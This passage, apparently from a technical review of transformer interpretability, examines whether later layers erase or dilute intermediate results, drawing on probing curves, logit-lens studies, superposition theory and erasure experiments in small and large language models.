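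The evidence from trained models is mixed. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 768-dimensional model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model. The model used only about a quarter of its dimensions, and the same quarter at every depth. Two components that Oskin added could pass a signal between them along a random direction, and nothing else in the model was positioned to read it. These results are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of space. But content confined to 192 dimensions interferes twice as much as content spread over 768, so the dimensions in use could still be crowded even though others are free.

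A small transformer trained to sort numbers kept content that had served its purpose. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that the first attention layer's output is redundant once the first MLP has read it, and that researchers can remove it from everything that follows. The model had not removed this output itself, so any noise it added can't have been very harmful. But some of the models still needed the first MLP's output at the end.

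Other results suggest that old content is often worth keeping. *TIDE* (2026) describes a model that receives a fresh copy of information about the current token at every layer. Early copies seem to last for several layers, making further copies redundant in those layers. After that, the model benefits from new copies at intervals. Information that one layer no longer uses can evidently be useful to another. *Depth Memory* (2026) tested replacing the residual stream with each layer's output instead of adding the output to it. The loss rose by 0.0625, even though a separate memory still held the earlier outputs.

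A model with more than one residual stream can keep old content separate from ongoing computation without deleting it. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a 337-million-parameter model with two streams. Its middle layers work mainly in one stream and leave the other, which holds information from early layers, almost untouched. That second stream becomes active again near the end of the network. This fits the idea that storage and ongoing computation interfere with each other, but this model separates them instead of overwriting what is stored.

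Later components can also learn to ignore leftover content. Bietti and colleagues found that trained memories often respond to one part of their input and filter out the rest. The softmax in attention also helps by exaggerating differences between matches. Zhong and colleagues calculated that, with softmax, retrieving one of $N$ items takes about $\log^2 N$ dimensions instead of about $N$. The second premise therefore holds only for content that has no further use and that later components have not learned to ignore.

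**The unembedding as a reader.** A simple calculation shows how leftover content could change the final answer. Suppose the final vector contains the correct token's direction with strength 1, plus $p$ leftover unit vectors in random directions, and that the unembedding's $V$ columns are also random unit vectors. Each wrong token then gets a random score of size $\sqrt{p/d}$, and the highest is about

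$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{d}}\,\sqrt{2 \ln V}$$

With $d = 4096$ and a vocabulary of 128,000, 100 leftover vectors produce a highest wrong score of about 0.76, so the correct token usually still scores highest. With 1,000 leftover vectors, the highest wrong score is about 2.4, and a wrong token almost certainly scores higher than the correct one. The correct score and the highest wrong score are about equal at around 175 leftover vectors. Normalisation doesn't change which token scores highest, because it scales all the scores equally.

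Real directions are not random, and a model can place leftovers where they hardly affect the logits. Oskin's model seems to do this with the input token. Its bottom two layers erase the token from the direction that the unembedding associates with it and store it elsewhere. Oskin also summed every component's contribution to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. The contributions against that token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Cancellation at the output is therefore common in this sense, but these sums don't show whether the cancelled content was an intermediate result the model had finished using. Oskin attributes most of it to routine upkeep of the residual stream.

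**What training rewards.** This premise is true at the last layer but misleading in the middle layers. At the last layer, only the unembedding reads the vector, and only to predict the next token. In the middle layers, attention heads at later positions also read the vector, so training shapes it to help predict later tokens too. If the argument is right, clearing should be safest near the end of the network, and should occur in the middle mainly when the content won't help predict later text.

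Even if the other premises hold, erasure has drawbacks. A component must read information accurately to erase it, which takes parameters that could be used for something else, and an inaccurate reading adds new noise. It may be more efficient for later layers to write larger vectors, so that the leftover information becomes small by comparison without being erased. Ferrando and colleagues note that the length of the residual vector grows exponentially with depth in several models, which would have this effect. They call the idea that some components remove stored information a hypothesis.

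Some components do remove information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found heads in a four-layer model that erase most of an earlier head's output. But this doesn't show that interference is the reason. Interference limits what a matrix can store, but the idea that this limit leads models to overwrite information they have used is still a conjecture.

### Cleaning up noise between layers

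The theory of computation in superposition is more relevant to the conjecture because it concerns activations and follows them through several layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats an activation vector as the sum of the directions of all active features, from which each layer must compute new features. Reading a feature gives its true value, 0 or 1, plus a small error. The next layer computes with these inexact values and adds its own errors, so the total error can grow exponentially with depth.

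For example, if the error starts at 0.05 and triples with each layer, it is 0.15 after one layer, 0.45 after two and 1.35 after three. At that point, an absent feature can look more present than a present one. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each layer of computation, which doubles the depth. Their networks can then run for many layers while computing more features than they have neurons.

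Such correction works because the true values are known to be 0 or 1, so anything in between must be partly noise. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, recover the original features exactly by setting every reading below 1/2 to 0 and every reading above it to 1. A network can approximate this with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. One way to do so uses two units:

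$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5)$$

Every reading up to 0.25, such as 0.05, becomes exactly 0, and every reading from 0.75 upwards, such as 0.95, becomes exactly 1. As long as the error stays below 0.25 within each layer, it doesn't accumulate. In the growing-error example, a correction after every layer would reduce 0.15 to 0 before it could triple again.

Adler and Shavit also show that superposition allows far less computation than storage. A layer of $n$ neurons can represent a number of features exponential in $n$, but for the tasks they study it can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ of them. The next layer needs clean readings of the features it combines, which takes more capacity than just storing them.

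Hänni and colleagues also point out that a linear probe may perfectly separate the presence of a feature from its absence even when the margin between them is too small for the next MLP to compute with. Even a layer with random weights computes many combinations of its inputs by accident, so a probe may also find features that the rest of the network never uses.

Direct evidence for error correction in language models is weak. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small in which slight changes to an activation barely affected the output, as one would expect if later layers removed small errors. They also warn that real features may not be binary or sparse, in which case the theory would only partly apply.

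Removing noise also differs from erasing used content, because error correction keeps every active feature and removes only the small false readings of other features. Both theories use plain MLPs, in which each layer's output replaces the previous one, so a feature disappears unless the next layer copies it. But in a transformer, a feature remains unless a layer cancels it. To turn a reading of $x$ into $g(x)$ in the residual stream, a layer would have to write $g(x) - x$, which would erase a false reading of 0.05 by writing −0.05. The layer could instead apply the threshold only to its own input and leave the noise in the stream for other layers to handle, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either option.

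### A test in language models

If interference matters in practice, models should fail more often when they have to combine concepts whose vectors overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this without running the models on the combined questions. They recorded internal vectors for each concept separately and calculated a score:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

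Here $S$ is the set of vectors that represent the concepts, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are two of them. With two concepts, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between their vectors. Before comparing angles, the researchers subtracted the average vector of each type of prompt, because those averages otherwise obscured the differences between concepts.

The first experiments used small transformers trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice". The models made more mistakes on commands whose parts had overlapping vectors. The next experiments tested larger models on two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born, and included only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell steadily as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions with similar scores. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B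 showed a similar pattern.

The score also predicted errors when models had to recall facts in other languages. Here the researchers compared the vector for a fact in English with the main directions of text in the target language. The predictions beat the baseline for every combination of language and model except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained heavily on Chinese, may recall facts directly in Chinese without needing to combine a fact with a language.

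This is good evidence that geometry predicts failure, but weaker evidence that interference causes it, because the researchers did not change the angles and observe the effect on accuracy. Concepts with similar vectors may also be hard to combine for other reasons, such as being easy to confuse or rarely appearing together in training data. The researchers ruled out several such explanations in SCAN, but this is harder in large models.

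The test also involves concepts that the model needs at the same time, whereas the case for overwriting is about content it no longer needs. An experiment on such content could take an intermediate result that the model has finished using, add it back to a later layer at various strengths, and measure whether the model's accuracy falls.

### Other reasons for content to fade

Information may become unreadable towards the output for reasons that have nothing to do with crowding. At least three other explanations are plausible.

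One possible explanation is conversion to the output format. The middle layers mostly don't store content in the token format that the unembedding reads. According to Oskin, the model writes its prediction into that format in the last few layers rather than rotating existing content into it. This could hide older content from the logit lens, but it doesn't by itself explain why a probe trained on the last layer would fail.

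Another possible explanation is that the model specialises in predicting the next token. Only the unembedding reads the final vector, so training doesn't favour keeping information that the next token doesn't depend on. Later layers may overwrite such information indiscriminately, even if no component has learned to remove it. There is some evidence against a strong version of this explanation. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studied models answering questions about pictures. Nearly every attribute of the scene could be recovered from the residual stream at its best layer, whether or not the question concerned it. Much of this information could also be recovered from the scores of just the top two tokens, tracked across layers with a tuned lens. Irrelevant details had therefore not vanished, although results from the best layer don't show how much remained at the last one.

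The third is calibration towards frequent tokens, in which late components shift an uncertain prediction towards tokens that are common overall. The model may then output a more common token instead of a rare correct answer, even though nothing has erased that answer.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | When content fades most | What remains at the last layer | What would set it apart |
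|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | After its last use, and more when many other items are present | Little along the original direction, because a component has cancelled or outweighed it | Restoring the content makes other predictions worse |
| Output format | In the last few layers, whether or not the model has used it | The same information, in a different format | A probe trained on the last layer recovers what the logit lens misses |
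| Next-token specialisation | In the last few layers, if the next token doesn't depend on it | Less and less, without targeted cancellation | Changing the question so that the next token depends on it makes it persist |
| Frequent tokens | When the answer is rare and the model is unsure | The answer's trace, with a score that is too low | Common answers survive where equally well-supported rare ones lose |

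More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model, and the first two may depend on each other. If the last layers must write an answer in the token format, leftover information in that format is the most likely to compete with it, so conversion could create the interference that makes erasure worthwhile. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the question and answer fixed, add unrelated calculations to the prompt, and measure how strongly later components cancel the original intermediate result. The cancellation should get stronger as calculations are added if interference drives it, and stay about the same if only the format matters.

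## What decoding layer by layer finds

The four explanations for fading differ on what fades and in which layers. Researchers can test them on real models by decoding every layer and plotting how well the decoding works at each one. Some curves peak in the middle of the network and then fall, while others keep rising or level off near the output.

### Curves that rise and fall

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in its input. The 300 questions covered finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a 68-year-old retiree should buy high-yield or treasury bonds. Each model processed every question twice, once followed by a correct one-token answer and once by an incorrect one. A linear probe then used the vector at the answer token to tell the two runs apart. In all six models with usable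 results, the probe's accuracy started at chance, peaked between 21% and 52% of the network's depth, and fell by 0.07 to 0.12 from that peak by the last layer. In LLaMA-2 13B, it peaked at 0.85 and ended at 0.76.

This decline is modest. Marín tested each probe on five parts of the data, and accuracy varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between them. Picking the best of many layers also slightly inflates the peak. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same decline appeared in six models, though all six were tested on the same questions. The probe remained above chance at the last layer in every model, with accuracies from 0.62 to 0.76. At that position, the last layer has to predict what comes after the answer, which often doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

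Speech models show a clearer rise and fall. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models that take in speech and continue it in speech, using a vocabulary of both sound units and text tokens. Their training mixes the two within a sentence but includes no transcription task. In a model built on Llama 3.2-3B, the logit lens nevertheless favours text tokens from about layer 2 to layer 25, and returns to sound units only in the last three layers. When the model is given the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the text token "London" appears in its middle layers.

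For 62% of spoken words, the logit lens ranked the matching text token in its top ten at some layer and some position within the word. A second method, which compares vectors with the model's own vectors for written words, recovered 68%, and a linear probe recovered 88%. For random words of similar frequency, the probe's rate was 9%. These percentages count a word once it is recovered at any layer, so they cannot fall as deeper layers are included. When Sternberg and colleagues scored each layer separately, recovery peaked in the late-middle layers and dropped sharply near the output. Of the words the logit lens recovered, 38% stayed in its top ten for five or more consecutive layers.

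The speech result fits the idea that content fades when the model converts to its output format, here from text to sound. But the researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer, which should compensate for a simple change of format, and the probes' accuracy also declined. Either the conversion is too complicated for a linear probe to reverse, or the last layers also drop some of the information.

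Intermediate results in arithmetic seem to follow a similar course. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues found the intermediate result in Llama 3.2-3B for 64% of expressions (2,799 of 4,401). In those cases, it became the logit lens's top token in layers 16 to 27, most often in layers 18 and 19, and always just after an MLP had added its output. Because this measure detects only the top token, it misses the intermediate result once the final answer ranks first, even if the intermediate result's score has barely changed.

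### The generalization ridge

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, report a much larger fall. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's vector and the correct next token. In several models and tasks, the estimate peaked before the last layers, at what they call the generalization ridge. They think the layers around this peak hold information that carries over to new situations, while the last layers specialise in memorised patterns.

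The most detailed results come from GPT-2 Small, which the researchers fine-tuned on number sequences. Each training sequence increases by a fixed step modulo 13, with random numbers mixed in as noise, and the model has to predict the tenth term. The test used sequences with modulus 13 and with other moduli that the model had not seen in training. To measure accuracy at each layer, the researchers had the model answer directly from that layer, a method called early exit.

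| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26 | 0% | 41% |
| 9 | 0.29 | 1% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 73% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 43% |
| 12 (last) | 0.15 | 100% | 41% |

The estimate halves at the last layer. But for sequences with modulus 13, the answer cannot have been lost there, because the model still gets every one right. There are 13 equally likely answers, so the uncertainty before seeing the vector is $\ln 13$, or about 2.56 nats (3.7 bits). Perfect accuracy means that no uncertainty remains after seeing it:

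$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) = \ln 13 - 0 \approx 2.56$$

The unembedding is linear and gives the right answer every time at both layer 11 and layer 12. The mutual information with the answer is therefore the same at both layers, and the information a linear reader can use doesn't fall between them.

Accuracy on the sequences with other moduli doesn't explain the halving, because it fell by only 1.5 percentage points between layers 11 and 12. It fell by 14 points between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate stayed the same. The estimate therefore doesn't track generalisation closely, even in the experiment that illustrates it best.

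**What the estimator may measure.** Chang and colleagues scale all vectors to length 1 and compare every pair in a sample of 50 to 100 test examples. The similarity of two vectors is

$$k(z_i, z_j) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\right) = \exp\!\left(\cos(z_i,z_j) - 1\right)$$

These similarities form a matrix $G_Z$, which the researchers rescale so that its diagonal sums to 1. They build a second matrix $G_Y$ in the same way from the embeddings of the correct tokens. The estimate is

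$$\hat{I}(Z;Y) = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_Z \circ G_Y), \qquad H(G) = -\mathrm{tr}(G \log G)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, followed by the same rescaling. The quantity $H(G)$ is zero when all the vectors are identical and grows as they spread out. The estimate therefore depends only on the angles between vectors, and it can be very different from what a reader could learn.

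Suppose there are 100 examples in two equal classes, and the embeddings of the two class labels are at right angles. Knowing the class is then worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives these values for three arrangements of the examples' vectors:

| Arrangement of the 100 vectors | What the vector reveals about the class | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One point per class, at right angles | Everything (0.69 nats) | 0.56 |
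| One point per class, with a cosine of 0.98 between them | Everything (0.69 nats) | 0.05 |
| All 100 at right angles to one another, with classes assigned at random | Nothing about the class of a new example | 0.42 |

The second arrangement is as easy to classify as the first, but its estimate is less than a tenth as large. The third is unrelated to the classes but still gets a high estimate because its vectors are widely spread.

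The fall from 0.33 to 0.15 may therefore mean only that the last layer's vectors point in more similar directions. Comparing the average cosines at layers 11 and 12 would test this. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other measures of similarity, but those also depend on how close the vectors are to one another, so they don't rule out this explanation.

Changes in spread could also explain two of the researchers' other findings. When they deliberately overfitted a Llama model, the estimate rose again in the last layers, which they interpret as memorisation. When they cut GPT-2 Small to eight layers, the peak disappeared, which they attribute to insufficient capacity.

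The early-exit accuracies are more informative than the estimate. Between layers 10 and 12, accuracy rose from 73% to 100% on the familiar modulus and fell from 57% to 41% on the others. Late layers can evidently favour the answer that fits the training data over the correct one. But these accuracies only measure which answer ranks highest at the output, so the correct one may still be decodable.

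### Signals that persist

In other experiments, probe accuracy stays high up to the last layer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and read the vector at the "=" sign. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's upcoming answer, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum. Both became more accurate with depth and levelled off above 90% in the last layers.

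The researchers balanced the data so that the model got half of these sums wrong. A probe that is right about the true digit in 90% of all cases must therefore be right in at least 80% of the cases where the model is wrong. Comparing the two predictions, or training a probe to detect errors directly, identified the model's mistakes with more than 90% accuracy.

A probe might predict the true sum by decoding the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on layer 5, which recovered the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at that layer predicted the true sum much less accurately than probes in the last layers, so access to the digits was not enough. The researchers think the probes probably refine a noisy version of the result that the model has partly computed. When the model solved word problems step by step, error detection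 was slightly less accurate, at 80% to 90%, but again worked best in the later layers.

The number of tokens a model has left to write is another signal that lasts. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict this number at every position of a response. Using the joined vectors from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were off by an average of 37 tokens on school maths problems, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Probes trained on shuffled labels did little better than guessing the median.

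They also trained a separate probe for each layer of Qwen3-4B. The probes' error fell through the middle of the network and levelled off in the upper third, without rising at the end. The joined probe was still more accurate than any single-layer probe, so different layers seem to hold partly different information about length. These results exclude responses that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, so they don't show whether the signal persists in very long responses.

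Refusal is the clearest example of a signal that peaks at the last layer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and probed the vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For questions the model didn't answer correctly, a probe predicted whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe's accuracy rose with depth, reaching 89.4% at layer 28, the last. The best classifier given only the question text and simple facts about it reached 82.0%.

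Part of this persistence is almost trivial, because the probe was largely detecting the next word, which the last layer has to contain. The model's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei passed the probe's direction through the unembedding, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". In Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal probe also peaked at the last layer, but in Gemma 2 2B it peaked at layer 19 of 26.

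Larger models also carry signals about their coming response before they write it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B to predict which kind of response the model would give, with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87. This single figure cannot show whether the signal keeps growing, levels off or fades through the later layers.

### What fades and what lasts

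| What the reader looks for | Model | Reader and position | In the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer just read was right | Six models, 1B to 13B | Linear probe, answer token | Falls by 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Written form of a spoken word | Speech models based on Llama and Qwen | Three readers, within the word | Falls sharply |
| Intermediate result of a calculation | Llama 3.2-3B | Logit lens | Appears less often at the top |
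| Whether the question is about events after training | Qwen3-1.7B | Linear probe, end of prompt | Stays high after peaking at layer 13 |
| Whether the coming answer will be right | Qwen3-1.7B | Linear probe, end of prompt | Close to its peak at layer 18 |
| Refusal or wrong answer to come | Qwen3-1.7B | Linear probe, end of prompt | Reaches its highest value |
| First digit of the true sum | Gemma 2 2B | Several probes, "=" sign | Levels off above 90% |
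| Tokens left to write | Qwen3-4B | Linear probe, each output token | Levels off |

The information that fades in later layers mostly describes text the model has already read or steps it has already completed, while the information that lasts mostly relates to what the model is about to write. This fits the explanation that later layers specialise in predicting the next token. It doesn't rule out interference, because none of these curves shows what happens when the model has to hold more unrelated items at once.

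The studies used different models, readers and positions, which could produce a pattern like this by accident. Kazei's three probes are a better comparison because they read the same model at the same position. The probe for events after training peaked at layer 13, the one for correctness at layer 18, and the one for refusal at layer 28. This order fits the pattern, since it runs from a property of the question to a property of the reply. But the signal for events after training hardly faded, and the one for correctness was within one standard deviation of its peak from layer 10 to the end.

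A model that reasons without writing its steps down shows how finished steps can fade. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer to compute in six internal positions, each holding a vector instead of a word. The task updates a number repeatedly by the rule

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The researchers could read the intermediate numbers at these positions when there were two or three updates, but with four or more they could reliably read only the last one or two.

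Liang and Pan argue that the model can drop the earlier numbers because the task often makes them irrelevant. If $x_t$ is 10, for example, $s_t$ can take only five values, determined by the remainder of $s_{t-1}$ after division by 5. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any number except a multiple of the modulus loses no information, so all the earlier numbers still matter. In that case the model made more mistakes, and its intermediate numbers became hard or impossible to read. An intermediate result may therefore be hard to read either because the model no longer needs it or because the model failed to compute it.

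The pattern has exceptions. Gemma's last layers contain the true sum even when the model is about to write a wrong one. The true digit may persist because it is almost as likely as the wrong one to be the next token, so this is only a partial exception. The number of remaining tokens rarely determines the next word, but it may be related to how far along the response is, which often does.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy dropped in the late layers of Pythia-1.4B, even though their probe looked for the task that the model had to name next. Information can evidently become harder for a linear probe to read even when the model needs it for its output.

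### How the reader and position change the curve

The same information can produce very different curves. In Llama 3.2-3B, the logit lens found intermediate results only from layer 16 onwards, but a linear probe could predict them right after layer 0. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the intermediate result that it explains. For two random digits $a$ and $b$ from 1 to 9, the best linear approximation of their product is

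$$ab \approx 5a + 5b - 25$$

which explains 88% of the variation in $ab$. A linear probe predicts a sum perfectly if it can read both digits. A high $R^2$ in an early layer may therefore mean only that the vector contains the digits, long before the model has multiplied or added them.

The shape of a representation matters too. Sun and colleagues found that a probe with one direction and a continuous output failed to read the digits at every layer, including layers where other probes exceeded 90%. In the deeper layers, the vectors for the ten digits lie roughly on a circle, so no single direction puts them in order. Their circular probe projects the vector onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit:

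$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x)$$

It did about as well on these sums as a small neural network. So did logistic regression, which is also linear but has a separate direction for each digit. A flat curve from the first probe alone would have suggested that the model never represents the sum.

A falling curve may also depend on what the person reading the model's layers already knows. In Marín's experiment, the probe had to use one rule to separate right from wrong answers across all the questions. The logit lens can instead compare the two candidate answers to a specific question. After a wrong answer, the lens gave that answer about 11.5 times the probability of the right one at about 85% of LLaMA-2 13B's depth. After a right answer, it favoured the right one at the last layer. On average, then, the two runs were still easy to tell apart in the later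 layers, where the probe's performance was declining. But this comparison only works for someone who already knows which answer is right. The lens may also just be showing the token that the model has last read. Marín notes that distinguishing this from a rejection of the wrong answer would require a test with random tokens.

A sudden change at the last point on a curve could come from how the vectors are recorded. Kazei notes that the software library he used, Hugging Face Transformers, records the last layer's vector after the final normalisation but records the vectors from earlier layers unnormalised. This made little difference for refusal, where a probe on the unnormalised vector scored 88.9% instead of 89.4%. It could matter more for the generalization ridge, because normalisation can change the angles on which that estimate depends. Chang and colleagues used the same library.

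With few examples, the layer where a probe does best can be meaningless. On 153 questions about obscure facts, Kazei's correctness probe did best at layer 7, but its accuracy at every layer from 1 to 28 was within one standard deviation of that result. A classifier given only the questions did slightly better than the probe did at layer 7.

Whether a word can be decoded can depend as much on the token position as on the layer. In the study by Sternberg and colleagues, a spoken word typically covers six tokens, and its written form is usually readable at only one or two of them. For the model based on Llama 3.2-3B, the logit lens recovered 62% of words when a match at any position counted, 34% at the last position and 9% at the first. At early positions, the lens sometimes produced a word that sounds like the beginning of the right one, such as "pack" for "Pakistan".

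In Liang and Pan's two-step task, a probe could not decode the last input, $x_3$, at any of the six internal positions, but at the position where the model gives its answer, it assigned the correct value a probability of about 0.85. The model had brought this input directly to the answer position and combined it there with the intermediate result.

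## Experiments on components that remove earlier results

A decoding curve that falls in the late layers doesn't show why. To find out whether a component removed the information, researchers have to identify which component wrote it and which one cancelled it, then check that the cancelling stops when the second component can no longer read the first one's output. The clearest case comes from a very small model.

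### One head's output across four layers

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They describe erasure as the cancellation of a component's output after other components have read it.

To follow a component's output through the model, they use the projection ratio. For a residual vector $a$ and an output $b$, it is

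$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that $b$ is fully present in $a$, and 0 means that $a$ has nothing along $b$. For example, if $b = (2, 0)$ and the residual vector is $(2, 3)$, the ratio is 4/4, or 1. If a later component adds $(-1.8, 1)$, the residual vector becomes $(0.2, 4)$ and the ratio falls to 0.1. We can apply the same formula to a single component's output to measure how much of $b$ it removes. For the later component, the ratio is −3.6/4, or −0.9.

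The researchers ran the model on 300 samples of its training text and calculated the ratio for every attention head and MLP. The most interesting results came from L0H2, head 2 in layer 0 (both counted from 0). The ratio is about 1 once this head has written its output, stays there until the end of layer 1, and falls to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2's output. The median ratio of their combined output to L0H2's is −0.907, so they typically remove about 91% of what L0H2 wrote. The cancellation is only approximate, and in a quarter of cases the ratio was below −1.128, so the heads more than cancelled L0H2's output.

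These figures don't show whether the six heads respond to L0H2 or would write in that direction regardless. To test this, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors whose content the layer 2 heads copy, without changing where the heads attend. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on reading L0H2's output. The ratio fell again after layer 2 in this patched run, so later components seem to remove some of what remains of L0H2's output.

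This is good evidence of erasure, but it concerns one head in one small model, and the researchers picked that head because the effect was so clear. It is weak evidence of how common erasure is, even in GELU-4L. The experiments also don't show which components use L0H2's output before the six heads cancel it. The projection ratio measures only one direction. A head could cancel the output in that direction while copying the same information to another, where a probe might still find it.

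It is also unclear what L0H2's output contains. Its apparent effect on the logits hardly changes with the text, so it may not be an intermediate result like the 5 in a model's calculation of (2 + 3) * 4.

### Credit for cancelled output

Erasure can mislead researchers who use direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much each component contributes to a prediction. The method applies the unembedding to one component's output $c$ and compares two candidate tokens:

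$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c \cdot (u_A - u_B)}{s}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the unembedding's columns for tokens A and B, and $s$ is the final normalisation's divisor. The method assumes that each component's output stays in the stream until the end. If a later head cancels a component's output, the method still counts that output in full.

Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's credit with the credit that the erasing heads get from reading L0H2's output. Across 30 samples of training text, the correlation between the two was −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

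The researchers also wrote prompts designed to fool direct logit attribution. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". The method gives L0H2 substantial credit for favouring "bottom" over "top". But L0H2's credit stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text instead, so the head can't be how the model arrived at the answer. Other high-scoring heads did not keep their credit in the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

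Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token are typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Erasure could produce some of this imbalance. For example, if one head contributes 1 and another cancels 0.9 of it, the total activity is 1.9 and the net effect is 0.1. Unrelated components that happen to favour different tokens could produce some of the imbalance too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need activation patching, which Janiak and colleagues recommend using alongside direct logit attribution.

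### Dilution

Even when no component removes an early result, its share of the residual vector can shrink as later layers add to the vector. The developers of the Kimi models call this dilution.

The projection ratio distinguishes dilution from erasure because researchers calculate it before normalisation. Adding vectors of any length at right angles to $b$ leaves the ratio at 1, so dilution can't explain the fall to 0.12 in GELU-4L.

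Some dilution happens automatically. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers $L$ independent vectors of length 1. Their squared lengths add up on average, so the sum has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers that each write twice. If all 160 vectors were independent and equally long, each would be about 8% as long as the sum. To overwrite the existing content, a layer must write a vector about as long as the whole sum, which makes the stream longer still. If the stream grows by 4.5% per layer, it becomes 8.3 times as long over 48 layers.

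The residual stream does grow strongly with depth in real models. Ferrando and colleagues report that the matrices that write to the stream grow with depth at a similar rate to the stream, while the matrices that read from it do not. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the residual vectors of standard models became up to 120 times as long as those of models designed to avoid this growth. Later layers have more difficulty changing the direction of a longer vector.

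Whether dilution also hides information from a probe depends on where the new content goes. In the earlier example of a cancelled feature, the feature shifted the reading by 2 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 32 with a random direction would produce that much noise. If later layers add random content until the vector has a length of 256, the noise rises to 4, and the AUROC of a threshold on that axis falls from 0.998 to

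$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{4\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

This is almost as bad as the 0.56 from erasure. But if the later layers add nothing along the feature's axis, the AUROC stays close to 0.998, because normalisation shrinks the signal and the noise together.

Some recent model designs are meant to limit these effects. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such a design to a Kimi model with 48 billion parameters. It replaces the plain sum with softmax attention over the outputs of earlier layers (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). The layers' outputs became more even in size, and the model did better on every task tested. This suggests that dilution hurts performance and that later layers can often use content from earlier ones.

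A simpler remedy limits the vector's length without changing the shares. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dividing the sum of the first $n$ outputs by $\sqrt{n}$:

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

Every output shrinks by the same factor, so an early output has the same size relative to the others as it would in a plain sum. But its projection ratio would fall with depth even if no component erased it. Anyone looking for erasure in such a model would have to correct for this.

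### Signs of erasure in larger models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that repeats the patching test on a large model. The nearest measurement is in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten school maths problems and calculated the cosine between what each layer writes and the vector already in the residual stream. A negative cosine suggests that the layer is erasing existing content, and a positive cosine suggests that the layer is strengthening it.

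The cosine was close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while after that, and then largely negative until about halfway through the network, where it turned positive again. If the model erases results it has finished using, erasure should be most common after the layers that use them. But other tests by the same researchers suggest that much of the content is still needed until about the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a token's vector with an uninformative average affected the answer to an arithmetic problem mainly when this was done in the first half of the network. So the layers that seem to erase most come before the content stops mattering, although the model may finish using some results earlier.

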